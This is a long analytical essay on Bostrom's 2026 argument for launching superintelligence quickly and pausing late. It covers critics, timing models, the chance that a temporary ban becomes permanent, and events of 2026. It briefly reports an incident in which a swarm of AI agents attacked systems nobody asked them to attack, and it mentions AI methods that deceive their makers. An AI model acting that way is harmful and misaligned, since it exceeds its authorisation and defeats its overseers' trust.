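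Bostrom did not address this argument in his replies. Someone who firmly holds the person-affecting view could accept the conclusion on the grounds that people who never exist lose nothing. Most people would find the conclusion absurd, which is a good reason not to rely on that view alone. Bostrom said he would not rely on it alone, so the example counts mainly against readers who treat his results as advice.

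Habryka complained that the paper often states its conclusions without the "if", for instance when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. Bostrom asked how he could have been more up front, since the second half of the title is *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. Habryka answered that existing people care about future generations too, so the title does not reveal the premise.

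Bostrom has a fair defence here, because his abstract names the person-affecting stance. But Habryka is right about the sentence on surgery, which needs the condition Bostrom left out.

Bostrom also argued that governments are closer to his premise than to the impersonal one. They spend far more on amenities for the present population than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave debts to later generations. He recalled that the Future of Humanity Institute, particularly the philosopher Toby Ord, had tried to get British policymakers to consider future generations and had made only "very limited inroads". Habryka replied that caring less about future people differs drastically from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka's argument is stronger, because even a small concern for the future can greatly change the best launch date, as the calculation with a 10 per cent sacrifice shows.

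Bostrom's best reply was that his own earlier papers, including *Astronomical Waste*, had started from the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments decide. He asked whether Habryka would condemn those too. Philosophers often work out what follows from a premise without endorsing it. Habryka said that he liked the earlier papers because their premise was closer to the truth, which will persuade only people who already agree with him. He also asked Bostrom to discuss how much the results depend on the premise, which was a more reasonable request.

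The reader who recalculated the table raised another problem, based on a footnote in which Bostrom writes that P(doom) could also mean the expected share of the population that dies. Under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this horrifying, yet it is better for humanity's future than a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, since the survivors could have children.

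One objection is that Bostrom recommends a 97 per cent risk. He replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk "acceptable". This answers the objection. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The moral distinction is less convincing, because developers who launch a system they think likely to kill everyone are doing more than allowing progress to continue.

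The same reader suspected that the model might give another three-year wait every time somebody used it, so that the launch never came. This objection fails because safety research lowers the risk during the wait. One year into a recommended wait of 9.4 years, the formula gives 8.4 more years.

### How other writers presented the paper

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support acceleration, using the surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" without the assumptions behind them. Bostrom called this "plausible" and said the same was true of much of his other writing. He wrote that he had no comparative advantage in being an "on message" communicator. One commenter replied that comparative advantage is an argument for trade, and that Bostrom knew plenty of people who would have helped him with the framing.

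Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, soon gave Kulveit an example in *Import AI 445*, where he summarised the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark explained that the best date depends on the initial risk and the pace of safety research, and described several ways a pause could go wrong. He did not mention that the calculations leave out future generations, or that Bostrom thought they supported no particular policy.

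Clark objected, with good reason, that a pause at the last moment would be hard to time. He said critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, where someone who grabs too early gets hurt and someone who grabs too late misses. In Bostrom's models, the decision-maker knows when AGI has arrived and can stop at exactly that point, but real developers might recognise it only after they have passed it.

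The economist Tyler Cowen posted Bostrom's abstract on Marginal Revolution without comment, so his readers saw the words "person-affecting stance", which Clark's summary did not include. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended Bostrom against misleading summaries in 2023, listed the paper in *AI #156 Part 2* under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" and called it "highly disappointing".

### Acceleration without consent

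Häggström had noticed hints of Bostrom's new position in an interview with Jonas von Essen in October 2025, but the paper still shocked him. He calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom dismiss attacks on the paper's recommendations, which Häggström considers reckless, by saying that they are only the results of a calculation. Häggström says Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for a future that may never come.

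Bostrom gave Kulveit much the same answer that Häggström imagined. The answer is honest, since the paper states its limits, but it doesn't explain why he published this half of the analysis alone when he expected people to quote it loosely.

Häggström overstates how far the paper favours haste. He mentions that it sometimes recommends an immediate launch even at a 95 per cent risk. In the simplest timing model, this happens only if safety research makes no progress, so waiting would not make the launch safer. In the later models, the best policy is usually to pause once AGI exists. Häggström's title, *Full speed ahead*, fits Bostrom's advice about reaching AGI but not about releasing it.

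Häggström's strongest argument is that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though he accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. He finds Bostrom's silence on consent "shockingly elitist". He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

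Bostrom's closest answer is again one he gave Kulveit. He wrote that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that the real decision will probably come from processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate". This is a good defence of studying the question, but the surgery comparison still fails because a surgeon must ask the patient before operating, however good the odds.

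A majority vote would not fully solve the problem either. If the majority voted to proceed, the minority would face a risk they had refused, and if it voted to wait, dying people would be denied a gamble they might gladly have taken. Still, a vote would be fairer than leaving the decision to a few companies.

### Other routes to long life and worse ways to fail

Several commenters said that ordinary medical research might also greatly extend life. Bostrom models the effect of death rates falling before the launch, but he never estimates how likely this is. If medicine had even a 20 per cent chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, their life expectancy without a launch would be 312 years instead of 40. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would then fall from 97 to 78 per cent.

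Bostrom replied that longevity medicine had progressed slowly. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause as late as possible. He also wrote that if people could somehow become safe "both individually and collectively", the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace. He accepted the main point but still gave no probability.

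Other commenters thought the model leaves out the worst outcomes. One argued that if powerful people aligned AI to themselves, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model allows only two results from a launch: long, healthy lives for everyone or death for everyone. If there were a third, in which people lived just as long but their lives were as bad as the healthy lives would be good, each percentage point of that risk would offset as much benefit as two points of extinction risk.

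Another commenter asked why everyone should expect to receive the treatments. If only about 3,000 billionaires received them, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom places most questions about distribution outside the paper's scope, and he did not answer either objection in the discussion. Both objections, if correct, lower the value of launching at all. They favour a longer wait only if people would use the time to distribute power and medicine more fairly.

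### Danger on the way to AGI

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds a model that challenges the advice to move quickly until AGI exists. Gan uses a timing condition from Binder and Bostrom but assumes that nobody knows how productive safety research is. He measures the harm of delay by the services an AI company's customers lose, while Bostrom measures it by lost years of life.

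Bostrom's model assumes that all the danger from AI comes from a single launch. In Gan's model, danger builds up each month an AI system is in use and rises again whenever the company trains a stronger one. A late pause therefore cannot undo risks the company has already taken.

Gan tests this in a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, a company takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A regulator limits the risk to about 1 per cent a month and allows at most 12 months of delay, to keep a rival from catching up. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. Even if the company devoted all its computing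 power to safety research, it would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If that research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot enforce both limits.

Gan's main plan puts the pause at the beginning. The company first devotes all its computing power to safety, then follows its original development schedule several months late. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it for that schedule instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. One version of the plan, at the lowest productivity for which it works, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

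These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, and Gan accepts Bostrom's point that later research may be more productive. But the model shows that "swift to harbor" is good advice only if little can go wrong on the way there.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) drops Bostrom's assumption that one decision-maker controls the date. In this model, each country chooses its best response to its rival's policy. When the chance of catastrophe is high enough, pausing becomes the best response even for a self-interested country. The threshold depends on the gap in AI capability between the two countries.

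### The analysis Bostrom set aside

Stephen McAleese, who shared the abstract on LessWrong, asked why Bostrom had shifted his emphasis from the interests of future people to the benefits to living people. McAleese quoted the end of *Superintelligence*, which calls reducing existential risk our principal moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

That phrase partly answers the question, because it shows that Bostrom's 2014 conclusion was conditional too. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, he adds that previous work had mostly taken the impersonal view. This is a good reason to study the other view, but a weaker reason to publish that study without the companion analysis he had planned.

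The impersonal analysis could reverse Bostrom's result. On that view, the main risk of waiting is that humanity loses its future in some other way before the launch. The table shows how much this matters in Binder's model, which Bostrom adapted, assuming that safety research removes 10 per cent of AI's risk each year.

| Yearly chance of losing humanity's future while waiting | Launch once AI risk falls to | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
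|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 14 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 3% | 22% | None | 8 years |

Bostrom's simplest timing model gives waits of eight months and 9.4 years for the same two levels of initial risk. If the world is fairly safe without superintelligence, the impersonal view therefore supports decades of preparation rather than the months or years he recommends. At a 20 per cent risk, it supports an immediate launch only if the yearly danger of waiting is above about 2.6 per cent.

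Other writers had worked on parts of this problem. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers how the arrival date of superintelligence changes the total risk to humanity. In a footnote, Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. The impersonal view does not automatically favour delay, because faster growth could shorten this period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raised the risk for a while.

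If the present yearly risk of extinction is as low as Bostrom thinks, a yearly danger of 2.6 per cent would have to come mostly from new technologies or from permanent stagnation. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom repeated his point from the cosmic-host paper that speed may reduce the risk of stagnation. His case for speed could therefore still hold under the changed moral view, but only if waiting carries a substantial risk that humanity never builds superintelligence.

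## Could a temporary halt become permanent?

Bostrom's warning about a permanent ban rests on the political prediction that people who stop AI development for a few years may never restart it. He discusses this most fully near the end of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. Permanence is the last item on the list, and several of the other harms would make a permanent ban less likely.

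### How a pause could backfire

Frightened legislators might pass what Bostrom calls "safety theater", rules that add costs and slow useful products without reducing the serious risks. Companies might then move their safety researchers from hard technical problems to paperwork.

If the United States stopped, development could also move to less cooperative countries or less scrupulous companies, or go underground. Each country would be tempted to cheat on an international agreement, because a government that secretly kept training models would gain most when everyone else had stopped. Accusations of cheating could start a conflict.

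Governments would probably want a national security exemption from a halt. Bostrom fears that the exemption would push AI development out of civilian companies and into the armed forces, where outsiders could see less of it and developers would focus on destructive uses. A small group that controlled military AI might also find it easier to stage a coup.

A halt could also create an overhang, which is unused capacity that builds up during the halt. If governments stopped the training of advanced models for five years while the computing power available for a single training run kept doubling every year, the first company to resume could use 32 times as much as anyone had used before. AI might then advance in one leap, giving people no chance to get used to the systems in between. If the halt lasted until a home computer could run a dangerous model, nobody would be able to control it.

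Enforcing a halt would require officials to know who owns powerful chips and how the owners use them. Bostrom worries that the agencies created for this could push society in a totalitarian direction. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his earlier paper, argued that extensive surveillance might be necessary to survive some inventions, so he once thought this risk might be worth taking.

A campaign for a pause could do damage without achieving a useful one. If governments paused too early and found nothing useful to do with the time, they might refuse to pause later, when it mattered. If they ignored the warnings and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to those who gave the warnings. Some campaigners might turn violent, and AI companies might unite against their critics and sideline their own safety researchers. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign could also help, for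 example by winning more money for safety research as a milder alternative.

Bostrom gives no probabilities, so the length of his list shows little about how dangerous a pause would be. We also can't simply add the items up, because some make others less likely. If development continued in secret or moved abroad, somebody would probably build superintelligence eventually, and humanity would not stagnate. A halt strict enough to prevent such displacement would avoid its dangers but might never end.

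### Why nobody might lift the ban

In 2023 Bostrom argued that a halt could become permanent mainly through stigma and through AI tools that could lock in the prevailing opinion. In 2026 he added that its permanence also depends on how it begins. If officials impose a halt for a technical purpose, they will probably lift it once they have achieved that purpose. They are less likely to lift it if it follows a mass movement that "stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence", because any politician who wanted to do so would have to defend something voters had learned to regard as shameful.

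In a footnote he describes how people could keep postponing the launch without ever deciding against it. A swimmer who has resolved to go in stops at the edge because the water is cold. A steady discount rate would explain this only if she discounted the future by about 50 per cent a minute, which would be absurd in the rest of her life. Hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future steeply and the distant future gently, explains it better. A government might likewise decide in 2030 to launch in 2035, then choose 2040 instead when 2035 arrives and the danger is immediate.

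Even people without this weakness could delay forever if those deciding always had plenty of time left to live. Healthy 45-year-olds might prefer to wait twenty years. At 65 they would want to go ahead, but by then a new group of healthy 45-year-olds might be in charge and prefer to wait another twenty.

This succession of cautious groups continues only if safety research stalls. As long as AI keeps getting safer, each group has less reason to wait than the one before. Under Bostrom's timing formula, if the people in charge always had a death rate of 0.2 per cent a year, they would launch after about 27 years, provided an initial risk of 20 per cent fell by a tenth each year. That would be a very long delay for people now alive, but not a permanent one.

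Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A tightly enforced global ban would also remove the best argument for lifting it, because no country could demonstrate the technology's benefits. When only one country bans a technology, its citizens can see foreigners benefit from it and its government can see rivals get ahead.

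### Three kinds of pause

The risk that a halt becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. Bostrom compares a pause in which a company uses up its own lead, a moratorium by one government, and a prohibition agreed between countries.

| Kind of pause | What would end it | Main dangers, in Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer stops and uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | The lead may be too short |
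| One government imposes a moratorium | The government changes its policy | Bureaucracy, militarisation, abuse of power, a halt that lasts too long |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | The countries agree to lift it | No exit if enforcement is tight, secret or foreign projects if it is loose |

As in his cosmic-host paper, he prefers the company's pause, which also needs no new agency. But he says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months. In his own models, the best length for a pause is often 1.3 years and sometimes 6.3. The kind of pause he prefers may therefore be too short to achieve what he wants.

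Bostrom suggests two ways to lengthen a halt. If the case for more safety work were very clear, the leading developer's closest competitor might agree to stop too, perhaps with encouragement from its government. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. He is therefore willing to accept an international halt if it is short and has an end date.

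He also considers letting developers deploy AGI as soon as they meet a safety standard. This might be better than an outright ban, but he doubts that regulators could define the standard precisely enough. They would also have a reason to keep refusing approval, since the public would blame an official who approved a disastrous system far more than one who turned down a safe one.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a pause that doesn't depend on a long lead over competitors. A company would stop its research on making models more capable and move those staff to alignment and product work. If other companies did not follow, it would start training again. The company would lose some time, but nobody would need to repeal a law.

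Irving points out that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, which makes it hard to get them to promise to pause if their rivals do. His own plan has a milder form of the same problem. A rival might announce a halt but continue some of the work under another name, and the company that paused first would have to decide whether this counted as a halt.

### Whether people would start again

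Katja Grace, who led the online reading group on *Superintelligence*, thinks people would have little trouble restarting AI development. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, November 2026), she wrote that the stakes of overregulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. She compared people who worry about never restarting to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. "Forever is a long time", she wrote, and a society that believed AI was so valuable would probably not forget about it.

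She also objected to the assumption that people today are so much more able to act than their successors that they should take huge risks rather than leave the decision to them. Our grandchildren could build superintelligence if they wanted it, and they would know more than we do.

Even the best-known supporters of a ban want people to build superintelligence eventually, which gives her view some support. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says that neither he nor Soares believes people must choose between AI now and no AI ever. But Bostrom notes that the treaty they propose has no time limit. The people who write a treaty cannot control the institutions that enforce it fifty years later, and whoever runs those institutions may not want superintelligence to be built.

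Grace's comparison also assumes that people would be as free to resume AI development after a halt as a man is to light a fire once his clothes have stopped burning. Bostrom disputes this. He fears that a ban would lead to stigma and AI-assisted censorship, so that the people who might lift it would no longer want to, or could not say that they did. Grace may be right that this is unlikely, but that doesn't follow from the value of superintelligence alone.

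Her treatment of bad regulation is also too quick. She argues that badly chosen rules would very often just slow AI down, which she considers a minor drawback. Her argument applies to paperwork and delay, but not to a national security exemption that moves AI into military laboratories or an overhang that makes the next advance more sudden. Both could raise the risk of extinction.

The LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argued the opposite on 30 November in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. The essay attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, and to the recent surge in investment. It argues that investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, and that investors are easily frightened and would be hard to win back once they left. A pause therefore "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little money or progress.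 wolajacy concludes that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that humanity may never get a better chance.

This is a more concrete mechanism than stigma, since a halt of even a year could ruin companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres. But it explains a long delay better than a permanent one. Suppose training a leading model costs $10 billion and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. After 25 years, the same run would cost about $10 million, which many universities could afford. AI also recovered from the earlier winters of the 1970s and late 1980s.

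Twenty-five years would still matter enormously on the person-affecting view, because well over a billion people would die in that time. Moore's law is also not guaranteed to continue, and wolajacy acknowledges that it depends on the general progress of civilisation. If chip makers now rely on AI companies to pay for each new generation of factories, a collapse in AI spending would slow the fall in prices too.

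### Halts that ended and halts that did not

People tend to forget how often technologies have been restrained. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* mentions weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and dozens of nuclear weapons programmes that states cancelled voluntarily. According to the study, people who overlook such cases will be too pessimistic about restraint, though it does not conclude that restraining AI would be easy or wise. Many of these technologies never came back, which makes the cases less comforting for someone who shares Bostrom's worry.

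Most technologies that have been halted were weapons or had good substitutes. A government that gives up a nuclear-powered bomber can still buy an ordinary one. Human cloning, an example in the 2023 pause letter, is similar, because few people want it and other fertility treatments meet most of the demand. AI, however, is already useful to hundreds of millions of people and has no good substitute.

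Genetic engineering is closer to AI in this respect. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Seven months later, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists replaced the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the danger of each experiment. The people who had asked for the halt wanted to resume the work, and they could agree on what would make it safe enough.

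Nuclear power shows what can happen when these conditions are missing. In 1976 California prohibited new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of highly radioactive waste permanently. The halt was formally temporary, but the federal government never approved one, and the prohibition was still in force in 2025.

Other American states did lift their restrictions, Wisconsin and Kentucky after 33 years and West Virginia after 26. Opinion can therefore recover from a stigma, though it may take a generation. But these states could see reactors running safely elsewhere and buy a working design from companies that had never stopped work, and a global ban would remove that advantage.

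### What the chance of repeal implies

A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how much depends on whether people could lift a ban. Suppose that a worldwide ban on advanced AI has a 2 per cent chance of repeal each year. Other existential catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, have a chance of 0.1 per cent a year, the same background rate that Binder used as an example in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Repeal is then twenty times as likely as catastrophe in any year, and the probability that catastrophe comes first is

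0.001 / (0.001 + 0.02) = 0.001 / 0.021 ≈ 4.8 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation for other chances of repeal. It also gives the chance that repeal comes within 40 years, the average remaining lifetime in Bostrom's paper.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Average length of the ban if no catastrophe occurs | Chance that catastrophe comes before repeal | Chance of repeal within 40 years if no catastrophe occurs |
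|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 50 years | 4.8% | 55% |
| 1% | 100 years | 9.1% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 16.7% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 50% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 91% | 0.4% |

If a ban had a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, half of all such bans would end within about 35 years, roughly as long as Wisconsin and Kentucky took to end theirs. Humanity would very probably survive such a ban, but a person with 40 years left would have only slightly better than even odds of seeing it end. A ban can therefore be a disaster for people now alive long before it seriously threatens humanity's future.

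Whether the ban is worth its risk also depends on how dangerous AI is. If a launch today had a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction, a ban with a 2 per cent yearly chance of repeal would improve humanity's odds only if research during the ban brought that risk below 16 per cent. If the chance of repeal were under 0.4 per cent a year, the ban would worsen humanity's odds even if it made AI perfectly safe. That threshold falls to 0.1 per cent if the risk of a launch today is 50 per cent, and rises to 1.9 per cent if the risk is 5 per cent. People who think AI is very dangerous can therefore reasonably accept a ban that would be much harder to lift.

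These figures assume that the chance of repeal is known and never changes, and uncertainty about it makes a large difference. If a ban has a 90 per cent chance of being repealable, with a 10 per cent chance of repeal each year, and a 10 per cent chance of being impossible to lift, catastrophe would come before repeal about 11 per cent of the time. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the ban can't be lifted. Using the average chance of repeal, 9 per cent a year, would wrongly put the risk at about 1 per cent.

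Bostrom's worry about a permanent halt depends mostly on the possibility that a government would enforce it with AI that can read every citizen's messages. Past halts provide some evidence about halts enforced without such AI, but no government that banned a technology in the twentieth century had it, so there is hardly any evidence either way about how likely Bostrom's scenario is.

### Brakes with a release

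One position between Grace's confidence and Bostrom's fear is to prepare to stop without yet deciding to do so. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) calls this "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI considerably as it approached systems able to transform the world, even after accounting for what people now alive would lose from delay. He adds that anyone who accepts that survival might require restraint but still opposes it has in effect decided that "our plan is to die" in those circumstances.

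Carlsmith is much less sure about restraint in practice. The most advanced AI depends on huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control, but research on better algorithms is far harder to monitor. For example, if such research each year halved the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, a project that required 100,000 chips at the start of a ban would need only about 100 after ten years. An international halt might then collapse long before it became permanent unless governments watched people much more closely, and the possibility of such surveillance is a reason to take Bostrom's fear of repression seriously.

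Carlsmith's essay also explains why countries might agree to an international ban without agreeing on how to end it. He separates "red-lighting", which means stopping all further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe. To judge whether a new system was safe, an international body would probably have to examine its algorithms, and countries would be reluctant to share those with rivals. Negotiators might therefore agree on a halt and leave the rules for ending it until later. Carlsmith warns that they may not have long to settle those rules, because the halt might not hold. If it did hold and the rules were never settled, it could become permanent.

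Carlsmith shares several of Bostrom's worries, including overhangs and political backlash. He is most concerned that an international regime would concentrate power, or that democracies would give up ground to authoritarian states. He still concludes that the option to restrain AI is well worth having.

Supporters of a ban could reduce the risk that it becomes permanent by specifying how it would end. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. This prohibition is temporary on paper, but scientists might never reach a consensus, just as the federal government never satisfied California's condition on nuclear waste. A ban that expired after five years unless legislators renewed it would put the burden on those who wanted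 to continue it. This would not help if the stigma were so strong that legislators renewed the ban automatically each time.

Some permanent halts would not be a loss. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* points out that if some kinds of work were stopped until they were safe, any that turned out to be intrinsically unsafe might never resume. If one way of building AI always produced systems that deceived their makers, humanity could abandon it and still reach superintelligence by another route. Bostrom's objection applies to a ban on every route to superintelligence.

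Delaying work on the ability to pause AI carries its own risk. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper presented at a workshop on technical AI governance, examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. On this account, the inability to stop could also become permanent. *AI pause the case for ASAP* questions the common belief that campaigners have a limited supply of "pausing credit" to save for when it matters most. Bostrom's advice to pause late assumes that governments or companies will still be able to pause then.

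### The 2023 forecast and what followed

In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom said that if attitudes kept changing for three more years as fast as they had in the past year, the world would be close to a permanent ban. Those three years ended in November 2026. For most of that time, the United States moved in the other direction. California's governor vetoed a safety bill for the largest AI models in September 2024, and Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

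Europe has delayed some of its AI rules and strengthened enforcement of others. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but an amendment postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. A few days after the amendment took effect, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web.

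On 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, as Lawfare described in October. A 19-day interruption to two products is far from a ban on AI development, but it shows that a government-imposed halt can end quickly when a company and its customers have a strong interest in ending it.

Pressure for restraint then grew quickly. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. EconoTimes, which reported in *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) that Sam Altman and Elon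 Musk agreed, also asked in its headline whether the call was a "strategic retreat".

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI is helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

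Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Bostrom supported pacing in November. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, which was to admit the evaluators. It did not promise the kind of pause Bostrom prefers, in which a company with a lead uses it up on its own.

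Others asked for much more. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. After that month's midterm elections, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argued in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that American voters wanted a pause on AI itself and that governments could stop AI by targeting chips. Krueger campaigns for this outcome, so his reading of the vote needs support from polls.

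None of this amounts to a permanent ban, but the possibility Bostrom described looks more realistic in December 2026 than a year earlier, because a court case and a public campaign now aim directly at stopping the most advanced AI. The new alarm differs from the stampede he imagined. Amodei, for example, was responding to faster progress and a specific failure, and he proposed that development continue at a slower pace.

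These events also test a few items on Bostrom's list. He feared that if people called for a pause, nobody listened and no catastrophe followed, those who had warned of danger would lose their credibility. That is almost exactly what happened with the 2023 pause letter, yet three years later the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. They also did not unite to play down the risk. Bostrom's concern about pausing too early has held up better. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

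In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Noah Rothman (2026) reports with disapproval that opponents of AI have taken the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as their model. That movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982, but neither government agreed to a freeze. Each believed that it needed the weapons as long as the other had them, and a government that sees AI as a military asset would have the same reason to refuse to halt its development.

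## Did Bostrom's estimate of the risk fall?

Bostrom's change of emphasis has at least five possible explanations, and each leads us to expect different statements from him.

| Explanation | What he would probably have said |
|---|---|
| He thinks AI less dangerous | Alignment is proving easier than he feared, or his old warnings went too far |
| He thinks a permanent ban likelier | The chance of a ban has grown, though AI is as risky as ever |
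| He thinks further warnings add less | People used to neglect the risk and no longer do, so he should work on something else |
| He gives more weight to people now alive | Deaths during a delay should count heavily in the real decision, as well as in a model |
| He thinks civilisation cannot safely wait long | War, pandemics or collapse are so likely that even future generations would benefit from speed |

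Several of these could be true together, but only the belief that AI is less dangerous amounts to a lower P(doom).

### The missing number

Bostrom seems never to have published an exact probability of AI catastrophe. Khatchadourian wrote in his 2015 New Yorker profile, also published as *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, that Bostrom "rarely makes concrete predictions". Bostrom is bolder about what machines will be able to do, and in 2026 he told Max Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that he thought "all human skills will be surpassed".

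Bostrom has mostly given bounds and comparisons for the risk of catastrophe. In 2002 he put the chance of existential disaster from all causes at no less than 25 per cent. Noema reported that he thought an AI catastrophe was the more likely outcome as things stood. But one listener recalled a lecture, given soon after *Superintelligence* came out, in which he put the risk of doom below 50 per cent. In 2019, according to Al-Sibai, he called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. This comparison is weak evidence of the size of the risk, since someone could think climate change very unlikely to cause extinction.

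Noema's report and the listener's recollection could both be accurate. "As things stood" may refer to a future in which nobody did more about safety, while the lower figure may take into account the work Bostrom hoped to encourage. Even then, "below 50 per cent" gives only an upper limit, so his estimate could have been 5 per cent or 49 per cent.

The most direct evidence of a change suggests that Bostrom's estimate rose. According to a listener's paraphrase, he told the podcaster Liv Boeree in about 2024 that his P(doom) had gone up. A paraphrase is weaker evidence than a recording, and this one doesn't include his earlier estimate or the size of the increase. But it counts against inferring from his 2023 remarks that he thought AI less dangerous because many more people had begun to take the danger seriously.

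The average risk of 50 per cent in the 2026 paper's model with safety tests is an assumption and not Bostrom's forecast.

Bostrom told Thought Economics that a leading developer should be able to pause for between a few months and a year, which gives a rough clue to his estimate of the risk. In the first scenario of his 2026 paper, pauses of about that length suit an initial risk of roughly 5 to 50 per cent. If he based his preferred pause on his own estimate, the estimate would lie in that range. But he may have chosen that length because no developer has a lead of more than a few months.

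Without a figure, nobody can say how much Bostrom's estimate changed or rule out a modest change in either direction. If it had fallen from 30 per cent to 20 over ten years, he could still honestly say that AI was very dangerous and that his basic view was the same. We can test only for a fall large enough to have changed how he described the danger.

### What he said in 2026

In a May 2026 WIRED interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, Steven Levy told Bostrom that *Deep Utopia* was more optimistic than his previous book and asked what had changed for him. Bostrom didn't name a change. He called himself a "fretful optimist" and said that his excitement about improving human life was consistent with "the real possibility of things going wrong".

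His optimism also depends on good government. When Levy doubted that the United States would share the wealth from AI with everyone, given how it treats poor people now, Bostrom answered, "You might be right."

WIRED's introduction is misleading about how dangerous Bostrom thinks AI is. It says his paper suggests that "a small chance" of annihilation might be worth the risk, so someone who read only the introduction could conclude that he now considers the danger small. His argument does not require the danger to be small. His models favour launching over never launching at far higher risks, up to about 97 per cent in the simplest one, and he told Levy that developing AI would raise life expectancy "even if it is quite risky".

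The introduction also says that he leads the Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed two years earlier.

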